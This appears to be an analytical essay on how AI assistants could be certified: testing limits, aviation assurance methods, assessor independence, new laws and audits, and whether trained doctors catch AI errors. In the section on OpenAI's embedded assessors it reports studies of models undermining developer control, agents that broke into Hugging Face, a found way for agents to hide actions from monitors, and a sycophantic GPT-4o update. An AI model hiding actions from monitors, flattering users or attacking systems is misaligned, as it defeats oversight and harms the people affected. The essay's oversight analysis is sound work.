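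Updates also undo the evidence from earlier testing. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a program. Only a long run without failure would restore confidence. An assistant that changes every few weeks could need 30 million new conversations without failure after each change. Assessors may not be able to assume that a small change carries a small risk. In 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to its GPT-4o model because it had made ChatGPT excessively flattering.

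Developers can also make a set of test conversations unusable for assessment by correcting the assistant until it passes them. The conversations are then no longer a random sample, so the assessor needs new ones that the developer hasn't seen.

### How well tests predict behaviour in use

For conventional software, Littlewood and Strigini cited industrial projects where predictions from testing had held up in later use, at modest levels of reliability. The evidence on AI is weaker. The evaluators NPR interviewed gave professional judgements, not measured comparisons between test results and later failures.

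Experts are mostly cautious about how much test results can show. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative beyond the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that evaluations become less accurate as they move from a model to a whole system, and then to several systems working together. This complicates certification, because people use the whole system. Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group for evaluators, still considers test results among the best evidence of safety that the industry has.

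Evaluators also have little time. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the Astra model before its release but received four. A voluntary standard for evaluators states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another testing organisation, told NPR that outsiders often get just 10 to 14 days' notice. Present tests may therefore be weak partly because they are rushed, which a law could correct, but more time would not solve the problem of choosing representative conversations.

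### Why certified parts do not make a certified whole

Certifying components works only if deployers can infer something about the whole system from its parts. A pharmacy, for example, might build an assistant from two certified components. The first is a retrieval system that finds the right medicine leaflet for a question. An assessor tried it on 30,000 questions without a failure, so its failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. The second is a model that answers questions from a leaflet, and it also passed 30,000 trials.

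A mother tells an AI assistant that her four-year-old has a fever. After some discussion of thermometers, she asks, "How much paracetamol can I give?" The retrieval system processes only her latest message and returns the leaflet for adults, which is a correct response to that message. The model then states the adult dose accurately. Both components have worked as they did in their tests, but together they have recommended an overdose for a small child.

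The assistant may fail almost every time a parent gives the child's age in an earlier message, even though adding the two components' failure rates suggests that it fails in fewer than 1 in 5,000 conversations. The sum would hold only if the components received the same kinds of input in the assistant as in their tests. The retrieval system's assessor had tested it with complete questions, and nobody had listed this as an assumption.

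Engineers calculate the reliability of machines from that of their parts, often with good results. Littlewood and Strigini warned that for software this calculation depends on a correct description of how the parts interact. Engineers usually take that description from the design, so it leaves out whatever the designer forgot.

Testers also cannot easily show that two components fail independently. Butler and Finelli imagined programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two programs would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually failed together once in ten million hours, a thousand times more often, testers could run them for a century and most likely not see a joint failure. Component certificates still help a deployer rule out bad parts.

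### Why engineers can't trace requirements through a trained network

Aviation can tolerate the limits of testing because it has never relied on testing alone. Under DO-178C, inspectors also trace each requirement to the code that implements it. Levy and Perl cite an expert's 2011 statement that no commercial aircraft had crashed because of a failure in software developed under the standard. Tracing shows whether a program follows its requirements, but the requirements may be wrong. In the 737 MAX crashes, which came after that statement, the fault lay mainly in what Boeing had designed MCAS to do.

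The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has explained why tracing requirements to their implementation fails for AI. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) wrote that engineers may be unable to fully describe a trained system's behaviour by dividing requirements into smaller ones, as they do for conventional systems. An earlier EASA report on design assurance for neural networks, which Zietsman quotes, states that "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic."

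An engineer can point to the line of code in a conventional program that compares cabin pressure with its limit. But in a network trained to recognise runways, no identifiable group of internal settings carries out the requirement "do not mistake a road for a runway", so an inspector cannot trace the requirement to particular settings or trace those settings back to the requirement.

EASA therefore wants evidence of how the developer collected, selected and labelled the training data, and how the trained system performs throughout its stated operating conditions. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have applied conventional assurance methods to a few networks, such as one that classifies runway signs, up to level C. Higher levels, where a failure could be hazardous or catastrophic, need new methods.

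Regulators and engineers are still writing those methods down. In November 2025 EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which responds to the EU AI Act with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. According to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025), the proposal prepares for AI that assists people or works in a team with them. In June 2026 EASA released further draft guidance that extends to other techniques, including reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards. EASA listed large language models among the emerging technologies for discussion at a conference that September.

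The aviation industry's standard for machine learning is late. Since 2019, a joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, has worked on ED-324, also known as ARP6983, which covers aircraft and ground equipment that uses machine learning. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, now due on 31 December 2026, with supporting documents to follow in mid-2027.

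According to Zietsman, ED-324 replaces complete requirements with a complete description of the operating conditions, code tracing with tracing of data and model versions, and fixed behaviour with statistical limits on performance. This may work for a camera that detects runways, because engineers can describe runways, weather and light fairly well. For a general assistant, the description would have to cover everything people might say to it.

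### Certifying a safety net instead

Supporters of certification can reasonably reply that the assessor doesn't have to certify the network if something simple enough to certify stands between it and the harm. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues built an example of this for systems that warn pilots of a collision and advise them how to turn or climb.

Engineers calculated the correct advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a large table. Even a heavily reduced version of one such table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, while a current flight computer may have 512 megabytes of memory. The researchers trained a small network to reproduce simplified versions of these tables. They then compared the network with the full table at every entry and stored the entries it got wrong in a second, much smaller table. In use, the system checks the small table first and uses the network only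 if it finds nothing there.

The best networks reproduced at least 97% of the entries and the small table corrected the rest, so the combined system gave the right advice for every situation in the full table. It took up almost a thousand times less space for horizontal manoeuvres and over ten times less for vertical ones. The researchers checked the network's answer for every listed situation, so nobody had to understand how it worked. For this kind of problem, the method removes the need to sample. However, the guarantee does not cover every point between the listed situations, and the tables for real aircraft are up to 10,000 times larger.

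It works because someone had already written down every correct answer. Parts of an assistant's work also have correct answers that can be written down in advance. A pharmacy could store the maximum doses of common medicines by age and weight, and an ordinary program could block any answer that gives a higher dose. The program would have to ask for the child's age instead of guessing it.

Other safety nets use a monitor that switches to a safe fallback when something looks wrong, such as stopping a car or shutting down a reactor. An assistant with tools can similarly do nothing and ask the user. An ordinary program could refuse any payment above £50 until the user confirms it, and an inspector could check from the code that this rule applies whatever the model does. Waiting for confirmation is usually safe, though it is occasionally harmful, for instance when it delays an urgent warning the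 user wanted to send.

Open conversation may have no safe fallback. Refusing to answer protects a user from bad advice about a headache, but it can harm someone describing a heart attack. A fixed message with an emergency number is better, yet it may feel like a rejection to a person in despair who has finally told someone. Handing the conversation to a trained human would often be best. But if the monitor raised false alarms in 1% of 12 billion weekly conversations, and each took ten minutes to handle, the company would need about 500,000 full-time staff.

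The monitor can also be hard to certify. Enforcing a payment limit only requires checking a number, but detecting despair or delusion requires a system that can interpret language. A list of forbidden words is simple enough to certify but misses anyone who uses other words. A trained classifier performs better, but it is another network whose requirements nobody can trace, so the assessor must again rely on sampling. Safety nets therefore help most with unauthorised actions and advice that someone can look up, and least with vulnerable users in long conversations.

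### Evidence that would settle the question

Researchers could find out how far to trust pre-release tests by checking predictions based on them against real use. Before each release, an assessor would publish a predicted maximum failure rate for each kind of harm and each main group of users. After release, a separate team would draw a random sample of real conversations, with the users' consent or under strict privacy rules, and judge them without knowing the prediction. If the predicted maximum were 1 in 10,000, a sample of 300,000 conversations should contain no more than about 30 failures. A sample of that size is large enough to distinguish the predicted rate from one twice as high. The team would also have to check whether users who agree to take part differ from those who don't.

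A second study could isolate the effect of testing on a model's behaviour. Researchers would match real conversations with artificial ones of the same subject and length, run the same model on both, and compare how often it failed. A large gap in failure rates would mean the artificial tests measure something other than behaviour in use, while a small gap would weaken Selsam's objection, at least for that model.

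The case for certification would be much stronger if the predictions held across several developers and many updates, including for children and people in crisis. However, by Littlewood and Strigini's formula, even ten correct predictions in a row would justify only limited trust in the next one. If real failure rates regularly exceeded the published maximum, assessors should stop putting such numbers on certificates.

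## Whether the assessors are independent enough

An assessor that hopes for more work from a developer has a reason not to publish a failure rate that would embarrass the developer. Without lying, it can test mostly easy cases, accept the developer's account of an update, or describe a serious fault as minor. The Boeing employees who made certification findings for the FAA were in a similar position, because Boeing, the applicant, paid their salaries. Customers can't see this leniency in a certificate, so they have to judge it from the terms on which the assessor works.

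### Conditions of independence

In many industries, the company under assessment chooses and pays the assessor. Some of the best evidence on how much this matters comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that changed this arrangement for a randomly chosen group of factories. The researchers assigned auditors to these factories at random, paid them from a common fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Under the usual arrangement, auditors systematically reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was typically higher. Under the new one, they were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories polluted less.

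The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from payment alone. The repeat measurements may have been essential, and they are harder to arrange for AI assistants. A second inspector can put a probe in the same chimney, but two competent assessors of an assistant may choose different test conversations and honestly reach different results.

The choice of assessor matters even if every assessor is honest. Suppose an unsafe assistant has a one-in-five chance of passing any single assessment. If the assessors' errors are independent, a developer that privately commissions five assessments and publishes only the best result will get a pass about two times in three. Rules therefore have to stop developers from seeking out favourable assessors and withholding reports they dislike.

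An assessor that sees only what the developer selects can approve a dangerous product in good faith. Access to the finished product may not be enough either. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks can arise while a developer is using a model internally, long before release. Apollo Research studies whether models covertly work against their developers. It gains or seeks much of its influence through such access, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

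Somebody must also be able to withdraw approval from a product that has changed or an assessor that does poor work. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an assessor's accreditation. It would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. They would also make assessors disclose their financial ties, standardise the terms of engagement, and impose a waiting period on people who move between developers and assessors. They discuss the risks of letting the audited company pay the auditor and call for urgent work on alternatives. Several of the paper's contributors work for assessors, including Apollo Research, METR and Transluce. These contributors know the work well, but their employers would benefit if governments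 required more of it.

### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state how much confidence each audit justifies. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ mainly in how much the auditor has to rely on the developer's word.

At AAL-1, the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the developer and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a baseline for the most capable AI. At AAL-2, their near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the developer's statements and examine risks across the whole company. At AAL-3, auditors would leave fewer assumptions unchecked, and at AAL-4 they could rule out significant deception by the developer.

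According to the paper, AAL-3 and AAL-4 audits are not yet feasible. No audit available today can therefore rule out that a developer has seriously misled the auditor. The levels describe how much confidence to place in an audit's conclusions, not how safe the product is, so an AAL-2 audit could give strong grounds for thinking an assistant is dangerous. Because assistants change often, Brundage and colleagues want findings to expire automatically once a key assumption no longer holds.

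A fully independent assessor can still check the wrong thing. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, warns that a badly designed scheme could overlook the most consequential risks, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. The Center, a US digital rights non-profit, cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much, and it gives employers considerable discretion over whether it covers their software. Wright and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. They couldn't tell how many of the others had broken the law and how many had decided it didn't apply to them.

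### What laws and agreements require

California's SB 813, which became law on 9 September 2026, provides for the regulation of AI assessors but does not require developers to use them. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to act on the selection and regulation of "independent verification organizations", bodies with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must consult working groups on standards, and each organisation it designates must report every year to the agency and the legislature. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, adds that these organisations must be independent of the companies they assess. It also describes the framework as voluntary, so a developer that expects a bad result can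 decline to take part.

Under an early draft of the law, private bodies approved by the Attorney General would have certified AI models and applications, and withdrawn the certificate from any that fell short. If a certified product injured someone, courts would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. Developers would have had a strong reason to seek certification, and to seek it from the most lenient certifier. Much of the harm from that leniency would have fallen on injured users. The summary of the final law mentions neither the certificates nor the presumption.

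Later drafts depended on a related bill, AB 1405, being enacted, and called for procedures to suspend or end an AI auditor's registration. The final summary doesn't mention these either. Illinois lawmakers have considered outside assessment in SB 315. In California, Adam's Law does require audits of companion chatbots that allow children, but the first are not due until 2029.

The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires yearly outside audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These rules have covered ChatGPT since August 2026. Auditors check whether the company has met its duties under the Act, which include assessing and reducing serious risks to public health, children, and users' physical and mental well-being.

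The company chooses and pays the auditor, but the Act restricts their relationship. An auditor can't have sold the company related services in the previous 12 months, can't audit it for more than ten years in a row, and can't accept a fee that depends on the result. The company must give the auditor access to the relevant data and premises. The European Commission receives the full report, and the company must also publish it, but may remove confidential information from the public version.

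A negative opinion doesn't take the service off the market. The company has one month to say how it will follow the auditor's recommendations, or to justify not following them. The Commission can also fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the Act. These sanctions are much firmer than California's, but the Act, like Adam's Law, sets no maximum rate of harmful answers. The first audit report on ChatGPT may not appear until late 2027.

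The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has no legal sanctions, so a company that fails its external audit or never appoints an auditor risks criticism but no penalty under the accord. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

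Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, cites recent firings at OpenAI as a sign of the danger of self-policing. Firings can also weaken outside assessment, because assessors learn much from employees, who may say less if they fear for their jobs.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI has begun to show what the accord may mean in practice. In September 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside assessors "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. On 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company named four organisations that would work with it on these terms or something short of them. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quote the descriptions of their tasks:

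- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training encourages models to undermine their developers' control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has occurred in internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

- METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, including failures that the company's own tests missed. It also intends to assess OpenAI's monitoring.

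- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has six weeks from early December to judge how well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour.

- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and correct training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

These tasks concern models during training and internal use. They may reveal a tendency towards manipulation or unauthorised actions, but none involves measuring how often ChatGPT gives wrong medical advice or fails a user in a crisis.

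Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies devices and workspace. OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and it decides on any request for further access. Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so its report would omit the most worrying result if it concerned one of those models.

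Transluce has some protection against abuse of these powers. It can disclose which requests OpenAI refused and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions. It can also take disputes to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted findings.

Apollo Research has similar rights, according to the terms Mowshowitz quotes. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence, but can't ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

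Critics have focused on access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' access is very narrow and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

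Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of the investigation and sets different terms for each assessor. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but some of the article's evidence comes from OpenAI, which acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed. Transluce also says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

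OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees and can obtain official statements about things they learn informally. Some screening is reasonable, since a careless or dishonest assessor could pass trade secrets to a rival. But the company decides what the assessors need to see, and they may not know enough to ask for what it has left out. On Brundage and colleagues' scale, the programme seems to fall between AAL-1 and AAL-2, because the assessors see an unusual amount of internal material but don't examine the company as a whole.

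Anthropic promised embedded assessors before OpenAI did. NPR reports that a recent outside report on Anthropic's use of AI to speed up model development has caused concern among researchers. But readers can't tell from a report alone who approved the assessors or what the developer withheld. To compare the two programmes, they would need Anthropic to publish terms as detailed as those Transluce has disclosed.

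### Free credits for an investigation

An assessor can depend on a developer without receiving any money. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, but companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and tokens, the units in which developers measure model use.

These gifts can be large. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, METR's investigation used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. Mother Jones reports that three researchers had six days on site and more material than they could read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had much worse judgement than human researchers.

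METR can't keep the credits as profit, so they are a weaker inducement than a fee. But a developer that supplies them can stop, and few non-profits could replace $400,000 at short notice. Another problem is that METR used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. A model may miss faults that it shares with the model it is analyzing, whoever pays for the analysis. METR could repeat the work with another developer's model and compare the results, but OpenAI would then have to let a competitor's product process its confidential records.

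### Evidence that assessment changes decisions

Even independent assessors with full access may have no effect. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that embedded assessments may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions.

Some evidence suggests that assessors' findings lead to repairs. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research examined the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its agents and found several weaknesses, including a way for agents to hide their actions. OpenAI said it had corrected those that affected its production safeguards, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The assessors had not verified the corrections, and their terms didn't let them disclose OpenAI's redactions. OpenAI also wanted its monitoring to work for its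 own reasons, so the case doesn't show how the company would respond to a finding that threatened a profitable launch.

Better evidence would come from decisions a developer didn't want to make. Before each assessment, the developer would publish its planned release date, the intended uses and the findings that would make it change either. The assessor would send its findings to a regulator before the developer responded. A public register would then show whether the developer delayed the release, restricted the product, repaired the fault or overruled the assessor, and whether the assessor confirmed any repair. If developers almost never changed their plans after a serious finding, outside assessment would be doing little to protect users.

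If a register is full of favourable reports, the products may be safe or the assessors may be timid. A regulator could find out which by adapting the Gujarat experiment. It would study deployers, thousands of which offer assistants for banking, health and customer service, because there are too few leading developers for a useful sample. The regulator would assign assessors to a random half of these products and pay them from an industry levy, while the other deployers chose and paid their own. Second teams would repeat a sample of assessments from each group without knowing the first results. If the assessors chosen by deployers missed many more serious faults than the assigned ones, customers should distrust certificates from assessors that companies choose. If both groups missed about as many, reformers should worry less about who pays assessors and more about their access and methods.

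## Training and licensing the people involved

Assessors examine an AI assistant for a few weeks. Advocates of training want to prepare the people who will be present when something goes wrong later. Aviation and nuclear regulators approve machines and also license the people who run them, because designers can't foresee every situation and operators have to deal with the ones they missed.

In January 2009, an Airbus A320 flew into a flock of geese soon after leaving New York's LaGuardia airport and lost nearly all thrust in both engines. The crew had a checklist for a double engine failure, but it was designed for one at cruising altitude, with time to work through the steps, and the aircraft was at about 3,000 feet. Captain Chesley Sullenberger started the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail that supplies electricity, well before that step in the checklist. He then landed on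 the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived.

Licensed operators can also make an accident worse. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open and cooling water escaped from the reactor. The operators had learned to fear having too much water in the system, and a misleading gauge made it look as though there was too much, so they cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted. US regulators concluded that operators needed better training, with far more practice in simulators.

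### What a licence consists of

A licence permits someone to do a defined task after supervised practice and an examination. The holder must pass further checks to keep it and can lose it for misconduct.

To fly a small private aircraft in the United States, a person generally needs at least 40 hours of flying, including 20 with an instructor and 10 alone. They must also pass a written test and then a practical test, called a checkride, which they fail if they fail any one task. The examiner first asks about the weather, the aircraft and the planned route. In the air, the applicant performs set manoeuvres within published limits. In a steep turn, for example, they must stay within 100 feet of their starting altitude and 10 knots of their starting speed. The examiner also closes the throttle to imitate an engine failure, and the applicant has to choose a place to land.

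A pilot's licence covers only what the pilot has shown they can do. Pilots need a further qualification for each type of jet airliner they fly. Private pilots must fly with an instructor every two years, and airline pilots typically face a check once or twice a year. The FAA can suspend or revoke a licence for reasons such as flying drunk or falsifying records. The system still depends on regulators correctly judging which aircraft are alike. For example, pilots qualified on older 737s moved to the 737 MAX without learning about its MCAS flight-control software.

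The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses each reactor operator for one plant. Applicants train there and make at least five significant changes to the reactor's power, on the reactor or in a simulator. They take a written examination and an operating test, in which examiners stage faults in a simulated control room and question them on a walk through the plant. The licence lasts six years, during which the operator takes an operating test every year and a written examination every two years. An operator who works too few shifts in a three-month period must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to the controls.

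Both kinds of licence are designed for machines that change little from month to month. An assistant that changes every few weeks may behave differently from the one on which a person qualified. Training would therefore have to concentrate on habits that remain useful after an update, such as checking a source before relying on it, and regulators would have to repeat the tests more often. AI companies have little experience with this kind of training and testing. Gutfraind and Bier list checkrides among the practices of high-risk industries that are uncommon in AI or entirely new to it.

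### Who operates an AI assistant

In a cockpit the operator is easy to identify, but with an AI assistant three groups of people each do part of the job.

Users are the only people present in most conversations. They decide what to ask, what to leave out and whether to act on the answer, and they can stop at any time. But people often consult an assistant because they don't know the subject, which makes it hard for them to notice a wrong answer. If the assistant uses tools, users may not see every step it takes.

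The deployer's staff choose the assistant's purpose, write its standing instructions and decide when a human should take over. Sometimes they also supervise it directly. For example, a clinic might have a nurse approve each message the assistant drafts for patients. The clinic can train and test her, and give the job to someone else if she does it badly. But at a bank whose assistant talks to customers directly, staff may see only a sample of the conversations, days later, so any correction they make to the instructions helps only later customers.

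The developer's staff don't follow individual conversations either, but they control the system for everybody and decide when to release or withdraw an update. An engineer on night duty who has to judge whether a rise in complaints justifies withdrawing an update has a job much like a reactor operator's. Gutfraind and Bier think software engineers pay too little attention to safety culture, in which staff look for risks and question hazardous practices. Nuclear and medical organisations build this culture through training and audits, whereas software companies may treat safety as a hurdle to building powerful products quickly.

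A pilot can see the situation and has the skill and controls to deal with it. The user of a public assistant can also see the situation, but the skill and most of the controls belong to people elsewhere, so licensing any one group would solve only part of the problem.

### What the rules require now

The EU AI Act contains two provisions on the people who work with AI. The first concerns AI literacy, the knowledge someone needs to use AI sensibly and recognise its risks. From February 2025, the Act required developers and deployers to take measures to give their staff enough of this knowledge. The 2026 amendment began as a European Commission proposal to have governments and the Commission encourage such training instead of making companies responsible for it. Neither the original duty nor the proposal required an examination or a minimum number of training hours.

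The second provision, on human oversight, applies only to high-risk systems. The maker must design the system so that a person can understand its limits, notice faults, disregard its output and stop it. The Act specifies that this person should stay aware of automation bias. The deployer must choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. The amendment postponed these and the other duties on high-risk systems until at least December 2027.

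The demand for authority is sensible, because a trained person who has ten seconds per case and no power to refuse can't do much. According to research cited in *From model failure to system harm*, a paper on AI in healthcare, clinicians likewise need knowledge, time to think, the right to decide, and a real opportunity to intervene. Still, the Act leaves each deployer to judge its own staff's competence. Most general assistants also fall outside the high-risk rules, so nobody has to oversee their conversations.

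Doctors and lawyers have stricter duties because they already hold licences. The Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license doctors in the United States, says doctors remain responsible for decisions they make with AI. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 requires law firms' managers to set clear policies on generative AI. According to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, the amount of checking required under the opinion depends on the tool and the task.

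Courts disagree about whether to add a specific duty to check. According to eDiscovery Today's *Hallucinations by US Lawyers Aren't as Bad* (2026), the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit considered requiring everyone who files a document to certify that they hadn't used generative AI or that a human had checked any AI-generated text, but decided against it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a change to one state's court rules under which filers must verify that the authorities they cite exist.

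### Verified access to security tools

The closest thing to a licence for using an AI assistant is verification by its developer. A model that can find weaknesses in software helps both the people who repair them and the criminals who exploit them, so OpenAI and Anthropic block many requests for this kind of help from ordinary users but allow more of them from people they have verified.

OpenAI launched its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026. Individuals prove their identity, companies can request access for a whole team, and security researchers can request an invitation to use more permissive models. Verified users are still barred from stealing data, spreading malicious software or testing systems without permission. Security professionals can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program for access to do legitimate work such as penetration testing, which means attacking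 a system with its owner's consent to find its weaknesses.

These programmes have a defined task, and the developer can withdraw access as a penalty for misconduct. But they lack the supervised practice and the examination. They check users' identities and intentions but don't test whether users can do the task safely. A verified professional could still carelessly let an assistant with tools damage a client's network.

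The developer also acts as the licensing authority, although it earns money from the people it admits. A pilot who loses a licence can't fly for any airline, whereas someone OpenAI excludes can apply to Anthropic or run a freely downloadable model. Verification makes sense against deliberate misuse, where the main danger is the user's intention, but it gives little protection against wrong advice because most users who receive it mean well.

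### Whether trained doctors catch errors

Licensing the people who use assistants makes sense as a safety measure only if trained people notice when an assistant is wrong. Researchers have studied this most closely in doctors. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned randomised trial among doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to instruct them, and how to evaluate their output critically.

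The 44 doctors each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, alongside their usual sources. Half of the doctors received sound recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians then graded the doctors' reasoning without knowing who had received which advice.

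Doctors given sound advice by a large language model scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%, according to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The flawed advice contained errors in only three cases. If those errors lowered scores only in those cases, the gap there was about twice as large. Using the advice was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the doctors in each group used it.

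The trial shows that bad advice can still mislead doctors after 20 hours of training. It had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped, and untrained doctors might have done even worse. Part of the gap may also come from losing good advice, since the trial compared wrong recommendations with right ones, not with no recommendations.

Two other trials are more encouraging about training when compared with each other. In Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, American doctors without such training scored 76% with a language model and 74% without one, not a significant difference. In a later trial of 58 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training, those using GPT-4o scored 71% and those using conventional online resources scored 43%, according to LUMS, the Lahore university whose researchers ran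 the trial.

The course may explain why the model helped the second group so much more. But without a model, the Pakistani doctors scored 43%, compared with 74% for the doctors in the other trial, so they had much more room to improve. The trials also used different cases and models. Both randomised access to the model but not training, so the comparison only suggests that the course helped.

Knowledge of the subject seems to protect people, though not fully. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms each group rated correctly.

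| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists misrated most of these mammograms when the suggestion was wrong. They would presumably have rated many more correctly without a suggestion. Explanations may not help much either. *From model failure to system harm* cites a study of 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and pictures explaining its output gave no significant protection.

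### Changing the display instead of the doctor

The most direct attempt so far to reduce automation bias changed what doctors saw on the screen. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 doctors trained in AI assessed six cases with help from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of ChatGPT's recommendations contained deliberate errors.

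Half the doctors saw only the recommendations. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, to give them realistic expectations. For each case, they saw an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. The researchers averaged ratings from three models from different families to produce it. Doctors who saw this extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

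This is good evidence that an interface can help trained people, although the true benefit may be small. The trial doesn't show which of the two warnings worked. The planted errors may also have been unusually easy for the other models to recognise, because a human had inserted them into one model's answer. When models trained on similar data make the same natural mistake, as they can, the light would be green for a wrong answer.

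*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which both doctors and laypeople deferred more to an AI's recommendation when they saw it first. A hospital could have doctors record their own diagnosis before showing them the assistant's, which would take some time but wouldn't require a training course.

Human checkers can also introduce errors by rejecting correct answers. Suppose an assistant is wrong in a fraction *e* of cases, and a checker corrects a fraction *c* of these errors but replaces a fraction *w* of the correct answers with wrong ones. The final error rate is *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*, so checking reduces errors only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*w*.

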